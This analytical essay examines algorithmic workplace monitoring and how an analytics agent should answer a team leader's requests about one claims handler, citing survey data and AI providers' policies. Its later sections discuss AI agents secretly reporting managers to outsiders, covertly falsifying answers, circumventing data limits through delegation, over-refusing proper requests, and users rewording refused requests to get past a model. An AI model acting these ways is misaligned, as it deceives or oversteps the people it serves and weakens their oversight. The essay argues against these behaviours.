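The newest European figures come from a Flash Eurobarometer poll that the European Commission published on 14 October 2026. It covered small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger "mid-caps". According to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), 42% of them use AI or algorithmic management, another 21% plan to, and 36% of the companies interviewed use such systems to monitor performance and productivity.

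The 36% is a share of the companies that already use AI or algorithmic management, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). It cannot be a share of all the companies, because the account that gives the 36% also says 47% use the systems for customer service, which is more than the 42% that use them at all. About 15% of all surveyed companies (0.42 × 0.36) therefore monitor performance this way.

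In the same poll, 90% of companies said that people make the decisions, and 49% did not trust AI or automated systems for decisions about staff. Managers at companies that gave both answers can still draw their own conclusions from the figure "34 minutes".

Other surveys put the share anywhere between 14.5% and 90%:

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| European Survey of Enterprises on New and Emerging Risks, 2024 | Firms | 14.5% use algorithmic management |
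| Joint Research Centre, 2024–2025 | More than 70,000 EU workers | Algorithmic management affects about a quarter; employers track the working hours of 37% |
| European Working Conditions Survey, 2024 | Workers, face to face | Algorithmic management affects 42.3% in the EU, from 27% in Greece to 70% in Denmark |
| OECD | More than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries | 79% of firms on average in the European countries and 90% in the United States use such tools |

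The first and third results are from EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service. It advises caution because the surveys asked different people and counted different things. Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI* summarises the survey by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The OECD percentages are from a summary by TUAC, a trade union body, titled *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025).

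Part of the gap between the share of firms that use algorithmic management and the share of workers affected by it comes from firm size. Suppose ten firms have 500 employees each, ninety have 20 each, and only the ten large ones use algorithmic management. Then 10% of firms use it, but it affects 5,000 of 6,800 workers, or 74%. Survey wording also affects the figures. Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026) counts workers who say that a computer program does a management task "to some extent" as well as those who say it does so to a large extent.

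All these surveys probably miss cases where a tool meant for analysing processes gradually comes to be used to monitor individuals. Workers can report only the monitoring they know about, and a team leader who once asked an analytics agent about a particular worker is unlikely to describe that as algorithmic management. EPRS notes that digital tools may work as algorithmic management even if nobody designed them for it.

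### Stress, satisfaction and output

The meta-analysis *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results for 70 groups of people from 63 studies into overall estimates. It expressed each effect as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1, where 0 means no relationship.

To show how large these correlations are, the last column of the table converts each one into a comparison of monitored and unmonitored workers paired at random. If monitoring made no difference, the monitored worker would be the more stressed of the two in 50 of every 100 pairs. The conversion assumes two equally large groups and bell-shaped distributions.

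| Outcome | Groups studied | People | Correlation (95% confidence interval) | Pairs in which the monitored worker scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | 56 of 100 |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | 44 of 100 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 49 of 100 |
| Misconduct at work | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | 55 of 100 |

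The neutral result on performance is the most awkward one for employers, who usually monitor workers to improve their performance. Siegel and colleagues had registered the opposite prediction before they began, and an earlier meta-analysis had found a gain. In a broader review, *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, König (2024) also judged the overall effect on performance to be neutral. König co-wrote the meta-analysis with Siegel, so the review is not independent confirmation. König told Scientific American that monitoring "isn’t going to matter as much as employers assume".

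In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), a separate team at George Washington University, found that workers have more positive attitudes where employers monitor more openly and less invasively.

The effects vary widely around these averages. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true effect on stress has a standard deviation of 0.18 between studies. About 95% of workplaces like those studied would then have a correlation between monitoring and stress of roughly −0.24 to 0.46 (0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.18). Monitored workers would be less stressed than unmonitored workers in some of these workplaces and much more stressed in others. The same calculation for performance gives about −0.21 to 0.19, so monitoring may change output in some workplaces even though the average effect is near zero.

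Two common practices, performance targets and feedback on results, seem to make monitoring worse for workers. The correlation between monitoring and satisfaction was −0.25 where employees had performance targets and −0.08 where they had none. Where the monitoring system gave employees feedback on their results, monitoring had a correlation of −0.31 with satisfaction and 0.27 with stress. The stress correlation means that if a monitored and an unmonitored worker were picked at random, the monitored one would be more stressed in about 65 of 100 such pairs. With feedback, the correlation between monitoring and performance was only 0.05, and its confidence interval included zero.

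Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, and the newest is from 2022, three years before Celonis put its agent on general sale. Forty of the studies are from the United States, and the participants were under 29 on average. The workplace studies took place mostly in call centres, where the work is more uniform than claims handling.

### Why monitored workers are more stressed

The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.00 in laboratory experiments and 0.16 in workplaces. Siegel and colleagues conclude that laboratory experiments probably underestimate the harm. That is plausible, because the participants' jobs are not at stake. In one experiment, for example, undergraduates put wooden pegs into a box for five minutes.

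But the workplace figure may also be too high. Nearly all the workplace studies compared existing groups or asked employees about their jobs, and employers may monitor the more stressful jobs more often. The same doubt applies to a recent Eurofound study, which, according to Aloisi and De Stefano, associates algorithmic performance monitoring with job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family.

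An invented example shows how such an association can arise when monitoring does nothing at all. Half of all call-centre agents are exhausted and a fifth of all office clerks, whether or not their employer monitors them:

| | Monitored | Exhausted | Not monitored | Exhausted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 call-centre agents | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 100 office clerks | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| Together | 100 | 44 | 100 | 26 |

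A survey that ignores people's jobs would find exhaustion among 44% of monitored workers and 26% of the others. Comparing only workers who do the same job removes the gap. Researchers can correct for occupation, age or company size, but they can hardly correct for a bad manager who both monitors people and shouts at them. Exhaustion can also lead to monitoring, if tired employees make mistakes and the manager then starts to check their work.

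A correlation like Eurofound's is still useful to a labour inspector deciding where to look, because if it holds up, monitored workers are worse off than others today, whatever the reason. But it cannot show how much less exhausted an insurer's handlers would be if the insurer stopped monitoring them. The true effect on stress probably lies somewhere between the zero found in the laboratory and the 0.16 found in workplaces.

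### Misconduct and hidden work

Employers also monitor to stop misconduct, such as working less than agreed, wasting the company's resources or humiliating colleagues. Yet monitored workers report slightly more of it. Siegel and colleagues suggest that employees may take monitoring as a sign of distrust and retaliate.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. Some earlier studies found less misconduct under monitoring, and others found more. Only one of the studies behind the figure of 0.09 took place in a laboratory, where researchers can randomly choose who is monitored. In the others, employers may have introduced monitoring because misconduct was already a problem. Participants also reported their own or their colleagues' misconduct, and people who hide misconduct from an employer may also hide it from a researcher.

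Workers' attempts to evade the monitoring itself are easier to observe. At the logistics company, distrustful workers took their sensors off or slowed down on purpose. Claims handlers cannot avoid the event log, but they decide when to record their work. B could read a complex claim, phone the garage and work out the answer on paper before opening the claim in the system and entering everything in four minutes. The log would show a fast handler, and an analyst studying why complex claims take so long would have lost the evidence.

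### Scored calls in British call centres

In *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) describe monitoring in which software evaluates everything an employee does. In November 2025 they surveyed more than 700 workers in British call centres and interviewed union representatives from eight of the centres. They found that 81.3% of the agents in telecoms and finance work under constant voice recording. This typically includes sentiment analysis, in which software rates the mood of a conversation.

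The official reason for the software is fairness, and this reason has some merit. Supervisors used to judge an agent by a sample of calls. Suppose one in ten of an agent's calls goes badly and the supervisor listens to five. The supervisor has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of hearing no bad calls and an 8% chance of hearing two or more. Two equally good agents can therefore get very different reviews. Software that analyses all the calls removes this kind of luck, and it can also show which problems are common and what training would help.

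Analysing more calls does not remove errors that the software repeats. Many of the union representatives suspect that the software is sensitive to accents and puts neurodiverse employees at a disadvantage. If it takes five points off for an accent, it does so on every call. Managers and software suppliers usually assure staff that only the technical content counts. Pannini and Benassi have not tested the software, so the suspicion remains unproven. But some workers have seen their scores drop without explanation since the software was introduced, and they cannot check the criteria.

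According to the union representatives, sentiment scores can affect variable pay by up to 40%. For an agent with a monthly bonus of £300, up to £120 could depend on the software's ratings. The representatives' job is to point out bad cases, and no employer's pay records confirm their figure.

In some of the call centres, agents could ask a manager to review a call that scored badly, while in others this was difficult. Workers felt less negative about the software where they could challenge scores and managers could correct its mistakes. Employers who allow this may also treat their staff better in other ways, so the difference may not be due to the reviews alone. The quality of a review also depends on the manager, and many managers seemed to have a limited understanding of how the software scored calls.

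In the OECD survey, managers' most frequent concern about algorithmic management was that nobody is clearly accountable for a wrong decision. The next most frequent were being unable to follow the system's logic and then poor protection of workers' physical and mental health.

### Consulting workers about the design

In many of the British call centres, employers consulted staff only after deciding to adopt the software. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) describes a laboratory experiment for the OECD, with workers from three German manufacturing firms, in which consultation came first. The researchers simulated an algorithmic management system whose settings affected both the firm's productivity and the quality of the workers' jobs. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed how to set it up.

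They agreed on a design that, in their judgement, kept the productivity gains and improved the jobs. Nobody ran that design in a factory for a year and measured the output, so the experiment does not show that consultation preserved productivity, as summaries of it often claim. All three firms were also German, with works councils that are used to such negotiations. Milanez calls for further experiments with more participants, in other sectors and countries.

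Workers and managers in the experiment found settings that both could accept, at least in a simulation. This counters one objection to consultation, that the two groups want incompatible things from such a system.

### Where monitoring helps

Some studies find that monitoring improves work. In the first of two field studies in *The Invisible Eye?*, employees assessed at shorter intervals had better call quality. This supports frequent over occasional feedback, but the study compared degrees of monitoring, so it does not show how the same people would perform without any.

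Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance*, collected data from 223 employees in China at two points in time. Monitoring intended to develop employees and monitoring intended to prevent misconduct were both associated with better performance. Employees' confidence in their own abilities accounted for part of the association. However, confident employees may both perform well and view monitoring more favourably, and a sample of this size cannot outweigh the meta-analysis.

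An experiment with airline captains, which Siegel and colleagues cite, is harder to dismiss because it took place at work. The captains saved fuel, especially when they had a target to reach. But captains have much more control over the fuel a flight burns than claims handlers have over the minutes a claim takes, so the result is a better argument for monitoring captains than for timing B.

The evidence on whether monitoring makes workers safer is mixed, and the effect depends on how employers use the data. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of Amazon warehouse workers, cites research in which tracking made women who work for gig platforms feel safer. An employer can also use a location device solely to find people after an accident. But according to HR Dive, the US Government Accountability Office warned in 2025 that monitoring tools can increase anxiety, or the risk of injury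 if workers hurry to meet productivity goals.

The argument that monitoring makes workloads fairer is supported more by examples than by measured effects. The Australian company could identify employees who slow down when overloaded, but Pika and colleagues did not report whether anyone's workload fell afterwards.

### When workers do not know

Most of this research concerns monitoring that workers knew about. Many of the studies relied on employees' own reports of how much they were monitored, which leave out any monitoring they were unaware of. The findings therefore apply only in part when a team leader quietly asks an agent about B.

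As long as B does not know about the question, it cannot cause B stress or resentment, so the main harm found in the meta-analyses does not arise. B also cannot improve in response. Feedback, training and lighter workloads all require the employer to tell B something or change something for B's benefit, so an employer that uses process data secretly cannot cite studies of feedback in its favour.

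A wrong comparison still harms B. In the call centres, workers resented the software less where they could challenge a score, but B cannot challenge a figure without knowing it exists.

B may also find out later, perhaps through a colleague. The effect could then be worse than that of open monitoring, since Ravid and colleagues link openness to better attitudes. The closest test in Siegel and colleagues' data compares people who were not told why they were being monitored with people who knew it was about performance. Monitoring had a stronger negative correlation with satisfaction among those given no explanation (−0.17 versus −0.09). But there were only four groups of each kind, the confidence intervals overlapped, and the difference for stress was in the opposite direction. The studies give little reason to expect a particular size of effect.

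Many office workers know that the claims system stores their names and times, but not whether anyone looks at them. The German Federal Labour Court inferred a pressure to conform from a related uncertainty, but Siegel and colleagues had no category to test for it. Some workers have reason to be suspicious, since a union representative told Euronews (2025) that workplaces often introduce new performance metrics without informing unions or staff. To test the effect of this uncertainty, a study would have to compare claims handlers who know that managers can query the log with handlers who also know when a manager has done so.

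## How an analytics agent should handle requests about individuals

When a team leader asks an analytics agent about handler B, nobody who might object is present. Any limits on the answer have to be in place beforehand, either in the data the agent can access or in how its makers have trained and instructed it to respond.

### From late invoices to a performance review

Suppose garages complain that an insurer pays them late, and a team leader asks the insurer's analytics agent about the delays. The insurer connected the agent to its event log to find delays, and kept user IDs in the log because it also forecasts each team's workload. A works agreement allows searches for delays but forbids using the data to evaluate individuals.

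The team leader begins by asking why invoices are late. The agent should answer, because the insurer connected the log for questions like this, late payments are a team leader's business, and the answer need not identify anybody. A good answer gives the number of late invoices for each cause. Of 2,000 invoices last quarter, 300 were late. Of these, 210 waited more than five days for approval, 60 lacked a claim number, and the other 30 have nothing obvious in common. The agent should leave the user ID out of its search for causes, even though it can read that column. Otherwise "handler is B" may appear among the causes, and the team leader will learn something about a person from a question about invoices.

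The team leader, still looking for the delay, next asks which team is slowest. The answer now compares groups of people, and how much the team leader can learn about individuals depends on the size of each group. Suppose the teams have twelve, nine and two members. A figure for the pair is almost a figure for one person. If the agent left the pair out, the team leader could still work out their figure by subtracting the other teams' late invoices from the total of 300, which the team leader already has. The agent can instead add the pair to the team of nine and say that it has done so. It then reports that the team of twelve paid 198 of its 1,100 invoices late, or 18%, and the other eleven people 102 of 900, or 11%. The insurer's access rights should settle whether a team leader may see other teams' figures at all.

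The team leader now asks which user IDs in their team of twelve are behind the 198 late invoices. The purpose is no longer clear, because the team leader may want to ask those people what is holding them up or may want somebody to blame. The IDs don't hide anyone's identity from the team leader, who assigns the work. The agent should share only what the delay justifies and the agreement allows. It can say that nine of the twelve handlers have late invoices and none has more than 30, so the problem does not lie with one person. It can also list the invoices still waiting by case number. The team leader can open each case and see who has it, but will do so to get that invoice paid. The agent should then ask what the IDs are for. If a single handler had 150 of the 198, even the summary would be about one person, and the agent would have to ask about the purpose before giving it.

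A request to rank the handlers turns the search for a delay into an evaluation of people, which the works agreement forbids and a team leader has no authority to allow. The agent should decline, give the reason, and name the person at the insurer who could approve an exception. It can offer to show how much open work each handler has, in case the team leader wants to spread it more evenly. A ranking would be of little use to the team leader anyway. If a handler paid 8 of 40 invoices late, the rate is 20%, but with so few invoices the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere between 8% and 32%.

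Finally, the team leader asks for a draft note for B's performance review. The note would go into B's personnel file and could affect B's pay. The team leader may well have the authority to write reviews, and getting help with the wording is fine. The agent can therefore draft a note from what the team leader has observed and the goals that the team leader and B agreed on. It should leave out the invoice figures from earlier in the conversation and tell the team leader so.

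The agent should watch for the point at which its answer would start to identify someone, because it can detect that without guessing what the team leader has in mind. Remembering what the conversation was about isn't enough. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told models to assume that earlier context still matters when they cannot tell whether the user has changed the subject. That is sensible for most conversations, but here it could lead an agent to treat "Rank them" as one more question about late invoices.

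### Three policies

The answers above follow one of three policies that an agent's makers could adopt. The table compares them in the same conversation:

| Request | Do what the settings allow | Refuse to evaluate individuals | Give the least personal useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why are invoices late? | All causes, possibly including handlers | Causes without handlers | Causes without handlers |
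| Which team is slowest? | All three teams | All three teams, unless the rule covers very small ones | Two groups, with the pair merged |
| Which user IDs? | The list | No list | The spread of delays, the waiting invoices, and a question about the purpose |
| Rank them | The ranking | Refusal | Refusal until someone with authority approves, and an offer to show open work |
| Draft a review note | A note with the figures | Refusal | A note from the team leader's own observations |

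There are better arguments for doing what the settings allow than the table suggests. The employer is legally responsible for the processing and knows things that the agent does not, such as the terms of the works agreement or the reason for an investigation. Other people can also inspect the settings. If the insurer and its works council have agreed that team leaders may see each handler's open claims, an agent that withholds them whenever it has doubts overrides that agreement. But this policy assumes that somebody considered rankings when choosing the settings. At the insurer, the user IDs are there for the workload forecast, and nobody thought of switching rankings off. The policy would lead to drift there, because the agent would treat that omission as permission to rank handlers.

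If the agent refuses to evaluate individuals, handlers can understand the rule in one sentence and rely on it. A manager cannot get around it by inventing a purpose. The rule would also remove much of the uncertainty that troubled the German Federal Labour Court in the workload statistics case. However, it is unclear what counts as "evaluation". An auditor who checks whether the same person approved a repair and booked the invoice is judging individual conduct, and the insurer needs that check. B may also want figures on B's own work to show the team leader how many complex claims it included, and refusing that request would protect nobody.

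Giving the least personal answer that is still useful is close to the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, applied to each question instead of to the database as a whole. The team leader gets nearly everything that helps with late invoices. Asking about the purpose also alerts the team leader that a search for delays is becoming an assessment of colleagues, which they may not have noticed. However, the agent has to judge what a purpose requires and rely on the purpose the manager states.

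The agent can ask the team leader "What do you need the IDs for?" even though a rule in the 2025 Model Spec seems to rule this out. The rule told the model to assume the best when a user's intent was unclear and the request might be illicit, and never to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Here, the answer mainly determines which table is useful. A manager can still lie, but asking puts the stated purpose on record, so a manager who types "to balance workloads" and then pastes the table into a review has left a false statement there.

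The least personal answer is therefore the best default, provided that only explicit settings can override it. Written permission to show open claims per handler should count as explicit, but the presence of a user ID column should not.

### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents require

Most companies that build analytics agents use another company's language model, and that company's rules apply underneath their own. OpenAI's current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, also from OpenAI, explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly cover. The Spec now rests on five values. One is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A ranking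 clearly affects Handler B, although B is not taking part in the conversation.

The most relevant rules in OpenAI's Model Spec concern context, which includes earlier conversations, stored memories, files and tools. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the model should not use or mention context "merely because it is available". It should weigh the benefit against risks such as misinterpretation or the wrong audience. The Spec also requires "contextual integrity", the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's term for the idea that information should be shared only in ways that fit the setting it came from. In the Spec's example, a user has told the model she is pregnant, and a draft to her colleagues must not reveal it. Similarly, figures that the agent collected to explain late invoices do not belong in B's review.

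The example is easier than the insurer's case, because almost anyone would agree about the pregnancy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of the new examples for being similarly easy, because several reasons already point to the same answer and so they teach little about difficult cases. A team leader's request for user IDs is a difficult case, since the same list can help or harm B.

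The Model Spec ranks the instructions of an application's developer below OpenAI's own rules and above the user's instructions. Mowshowitz finds this order essentially unchanged in the new version. At the insurer, the developer is whoever writes the agent's standing instructions, and the user is the team leader. If the standing instructions contain the ban on ranking handlers, the team leader cannot lift it by typing that it no longer applies. Where the insurer writes the ban matters, because under the 2025 version, text returned by a tool has no authority by default. A database comment such as "do not analyse by user" therefore reaches the model as data that it is not obliged to follow.

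The 2025 version did not treat personal data as off limits in general. In one of its examples, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a table of names, class years and telephone numbers, and the correct response is to produce the table. A spreadsheet of handlers and their average times looks much the same to a model. OpenAI also acknowledged in that version that a model has trouble preventing some violations of OpenAI's separate usage policies, because those violations depend on what people do with the output afterwards. A ranking of handlers has the same problem, since the team leader may use it to move claims away from B or to give B a bad review.

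Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, describes it as a move away from training the model to follow a simple list. In the constitution, Anthropic discusses how Claude should weigh helpfulness towards its "principals", which are Anthropic, the operators who build on the model, and the end users. B is none of these and so cannot give the agent instructions. The agent still may not disregard B's interests, just as a personnel consultant paid by an employer may not disregard an employee's.

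Anthropic's rules for customers are more specific. Its *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November 2026, lists "evaluating a worker's performance or behavior" as a high-risk use. For such uses, a qualified person with the authority to change the result must review the AI's recommendation before anyone acts on it, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) applied these duties only to consumer-facing uses, so they probably would not have covered an insurer that rated its own staff.

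Anthropic's *Usage Policy* exempts business operations that do not advise or decide about a specific individual, which covers the questions about late invoices and slow teams. It also exempts internal analysis that is not the final recommendation, and the application of a fixed formula where the model exercises no judgement about the person. An insurer could argue that both of these exemptions cover a ranking by average minutes. The review note is harder to exempt because it recommends something about B. Even if the note is not exempt, B has a right to be told only if a decision follows. If the team leader reads the ranking and quietly stops offering B good projects, the policy probably gives B no protection, and European law leaves a similar gap.

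The policy's ban on surveillance probably does not close the gap, because it is more naturally read as a ban on covert tracking. It covers tracking a person without consent by monitoring their online activities or communications, including by analysing data collected earlier. Read literally, that could include log entries from a claims system. But the policy permits the evaluation of workers under the conditions above, so Anthropic can hardly have meant to ban every such analysis. The narrower reading also fits Anthropic's help page *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, which forbids using agents to monitor individuals' online activities or behaviours "without notification or consent". An employer that has openly announced its monitoring could claim to meet this standard without asking anybody's permission. Anthropic is stricter about its own smart reports and advises against any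 use of them to judge individuals.

### How far to trust the model's judgement

A model may not always follow the rules written for it. KIberblick notes that OpenAI says its models in actual use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The only way to find out how well a model follows a rule is to test it.

A test of how an agent handles requests about individuals would need pairs of conversations that differ in one respect. In one, a team leader asks for the number of open claims per handler in order to redistribute them before the holidays. In the other, a team leader asks the same question after remarking that somebody in the team has to go. A model that gives both team leaders the same answer or refuses both has not recognised the difference, and the test should count both kinds of error. It should also include conversations that approach the sensitive question gradually, since a model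 may handle a blunt request correctly but miss the same request after several harmless ones.

Even a model with a good score would wrongly refuse many questions in daily use, because most questions about colleagues are probably harmless. Suppose managers ask the agent 1,000 such questions in a year, 20 of them improper, and the model stops 95% of the improper questions and 5% of the others. It will stop 19 improper questions and 49 proper ones, so 72% of its 68 refusals will be mistakes, and managers will learn to see a refusal as a malfunction. This is another reason for the agent to ask for a justification before refusing, since a manager can give one in a sentence but may lose an afternoon to a mistaken refusal.

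A determined manager can also reword a refused request and try again. If each new wording has an independent 5% chance of getting through, at least one of 14 attempts will succeed about half the time (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). Real attempts are not independent, and a manager who learns which wording works will need fewer of them.

### Three objections

An agent cannot verify a team leader's claim that the works council has approved a ranking, but it doesn't have to either believe the claim or refuse for good. The insurer's agent can pass the request to the person who administers the works agreement. The new Model Spec takes a similar approach to payments, as KIberblick describes. An agent that pays bills automatically should stop and ask if a supplier's bank details have changed. It doesn't need to know whether the new account is genuine, only that a mistake would be expensive and that somebody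 else can check. Referring the ranking request may delay the team leader by a day or two if the administrator is away, but that is better than wrongly producing a ranking that the team leader cannot then forget.

Another objection is that caution blocks analyses that help workers, above all the balancing of workloads, which requires information about individuals. Much of that information need not describe anyone's performance, however. Suppose handlers A and B have 75 open claims each. A has 60 simple claims and 15 complex ones, and B has the reverse. With standard times of 10 and 40 minutes, which apply to everybody, the agent can calculate:

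A: 60 × 10 + 15 × 40 = 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours

B: 15 × 10 + 60 × 40 = 2,550 minutes, or 42.5 hours

The team leader can see from the table that B needs help without learning how fast either of them works. The table covers waiting work, rather than the completed work in a performance report. The method fails if the log has no field that separates simple claims from complex ones, though the repair estimate might serve as a rough substitute. The method also would not show who slows down under pressure. Finding that out requires a person's history, as it did at the Australian company, and an employer with a good reason to study it can seek approval for a limited project.

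The strongest of the three objections is that managers can simply use another tool. If a team leader is allowed to export the event log to Excel, they can sort it by user ID in a minute, so restrictions on the agent won't stop someone who wants the ranking. The restrictions still matter when a manager hasn't decided to evaluate anyone and asks only because it is easy, which is how process analysis usually drifts into monitoring individuals. Exporting the log is also a deliberate step that the software can record. But because managers can bypass the agent, its behaviour cannot be the main protection.

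### What belongs in the data layer

The main protection is to limit what data the agent can access, whatever anyone asks it. The insurer can do this by setting access roles and minimum group sizes and by removing columns. Because the data layer enforces these limits, users can't get around them by rewording or repeating a request. A works council can test the limits by running a forbidden query and checking that it returns nothing, but a model's judgement is much harder to verify. The limits also stay in place when the model changes.

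These limits cannot tell one purpose from another, however. If the agent can read the user ID to balance workloads, it can read it to rank handlers. The insurer can reduce this problem by giving the agent several narrow tools instead of one general tool that filters by any column, such as Microsoft's:

| Tool | What it returns | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Delays | Waiting times by step and by groups of at least five people | All managers |
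| Open work | Each handler's open claims in expected hours, without past times | The handlers' own team leader |
| Own record | A handler's own past figures | That handler |
| Individual study | Past figures for named handlers | Named analysts, for four weeks, after the personnel department and the works council have both approved |

With these tools, the agent cannot rank the handlers for the team leader, even if the team leader convinces it that a ranking would be fair. Every tool should also log who asked, what the agent returned and, for individual data, the stated reason. Someone outside the management line should read the log.

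The model still has to use judgement within these limits, for example to recognise when a list of open work is about to be used as evidence in a review, or when two permitted answers together reveal a third. It also must not try to get around the limits. An agent that can write its own programs might estimate a missing user ID from working hours and claim types, or get it from another agent with wider access. Mowshowitz points to a new note in the Model Spec that a model should not circumvent restrictions through delegation or indirect action. The insurer should not rely on that note alone, and should give the other agent the same limits.

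The data layer should limit which personal data each user can ever obtain, and the model should use only as much of that data as a particular question needs. If the insurer reverses these roles, it will load all the data and rely on the model not to disclose too much.

### Missing context

When it is appropriate for an agent to give figures about a person, for example in an approved study, the agent has to disclose what the log leaves out. A general warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't help, because the calculation may be correct. The team leader needs to know what besides the person could explain the figure.

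When comparing handlers, the agent should state how many cases and which period each figure covers, and whether the log records case complexity, part-time hours and absences. It should add that the minutes are gaps between log entries and may include telephone calls. It can also calculate how large an unrecorded difference would have to be to explain a gap between handlers. If simple claims take 10 minutes and complex ones 40, a handler's average is 10 + 30p minutes, where p is the share of complex claims. A difference of 10 percentage points in that share, which could easily happen by chance, would explain a three-minute gap. The 18-minute gap between A and B would require a difference of 60 points. This was the true difference in the original example, and the team leader could confirm it by asking whoever distributes the claims.

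The agent should also separate what the log records from what it has inferred. If the log records that B's invoices waited six days, the agent might infer that B is slow to deal with invoices, but that would be wrong if B was waiting for a colleague's approval. Under the new Model Spec, models should similarly distinguish what users have told them from what they have concluded themselves.

Caveats have a limited effect, because people tend to remember a number better than the conditions attached to it. A good agent should therefore put a caveat next to the figure and repeat it in any note or slide it drafts from the result. If missing information could reverse the result, the agent should leave out the ranking and explain what data it would need.

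### Declining openly and reporting secretly

Many agents can send email, so an agent that suspects a manager of breaking the works agreement could go beyond declining the request and write to the works council or a regulator without telling the manager. That would be a serious mistake, even though somebody who cares about B might welcome it.

When the agent declines openly, the team leader learns what it will not do and why, and can correct it if it has misunderstood. For example, the insurer may have approved an individual study last week without anyone updating the agent's instructions. A secret report gives the team leader no chance to correct the agent. In the invented year above, most of the 68 conversations that the agent stopped were proper. If it had reported them all, 49 managers would have wrongly come under suspicion because of a record they had not seen and could not contest,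 which is also why employees object to secret rankings.

The agent would also be acting without authorisation and sending confidential company data, probably including B's, to an outsider. The 2025 Model Spec told models not to share private data without explicit authorisation. In one of its examples, a frightened user reports a stranger outside the house at night. The model should advise the user to call the emergency services, and the Spec treats it as overstepping if the model contacts the police itself. A suspected breach of a works agreement is far less urgent. Staff would also have reason to worry about an agent that reports people on its own initiative, since it could report a handler for asking a clumsy question about customer data.

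Openness also means the agent must not resist a request covertly by pretending that the user ID column does not exist or deliberately blurring the figures. The 2025 Model Spec required models to be explicit when they could not fulfil an instruction. A manager who receives a false answer may act on it and harm someone else.

The insurer and the works council can still agree to log requests about individuals, as long as the managers know about the log. The agent then records the request like any other, and people decide what to do about it. If the team leader asks whether anyone will see the request, the agent should answer truthfully. If B asks whether anyone has requested B's figures, the agent should not guess, even to reassure B. It can tell B about the right to ask the insurer for a copy of personal data, and who at the insurer handles such requests.
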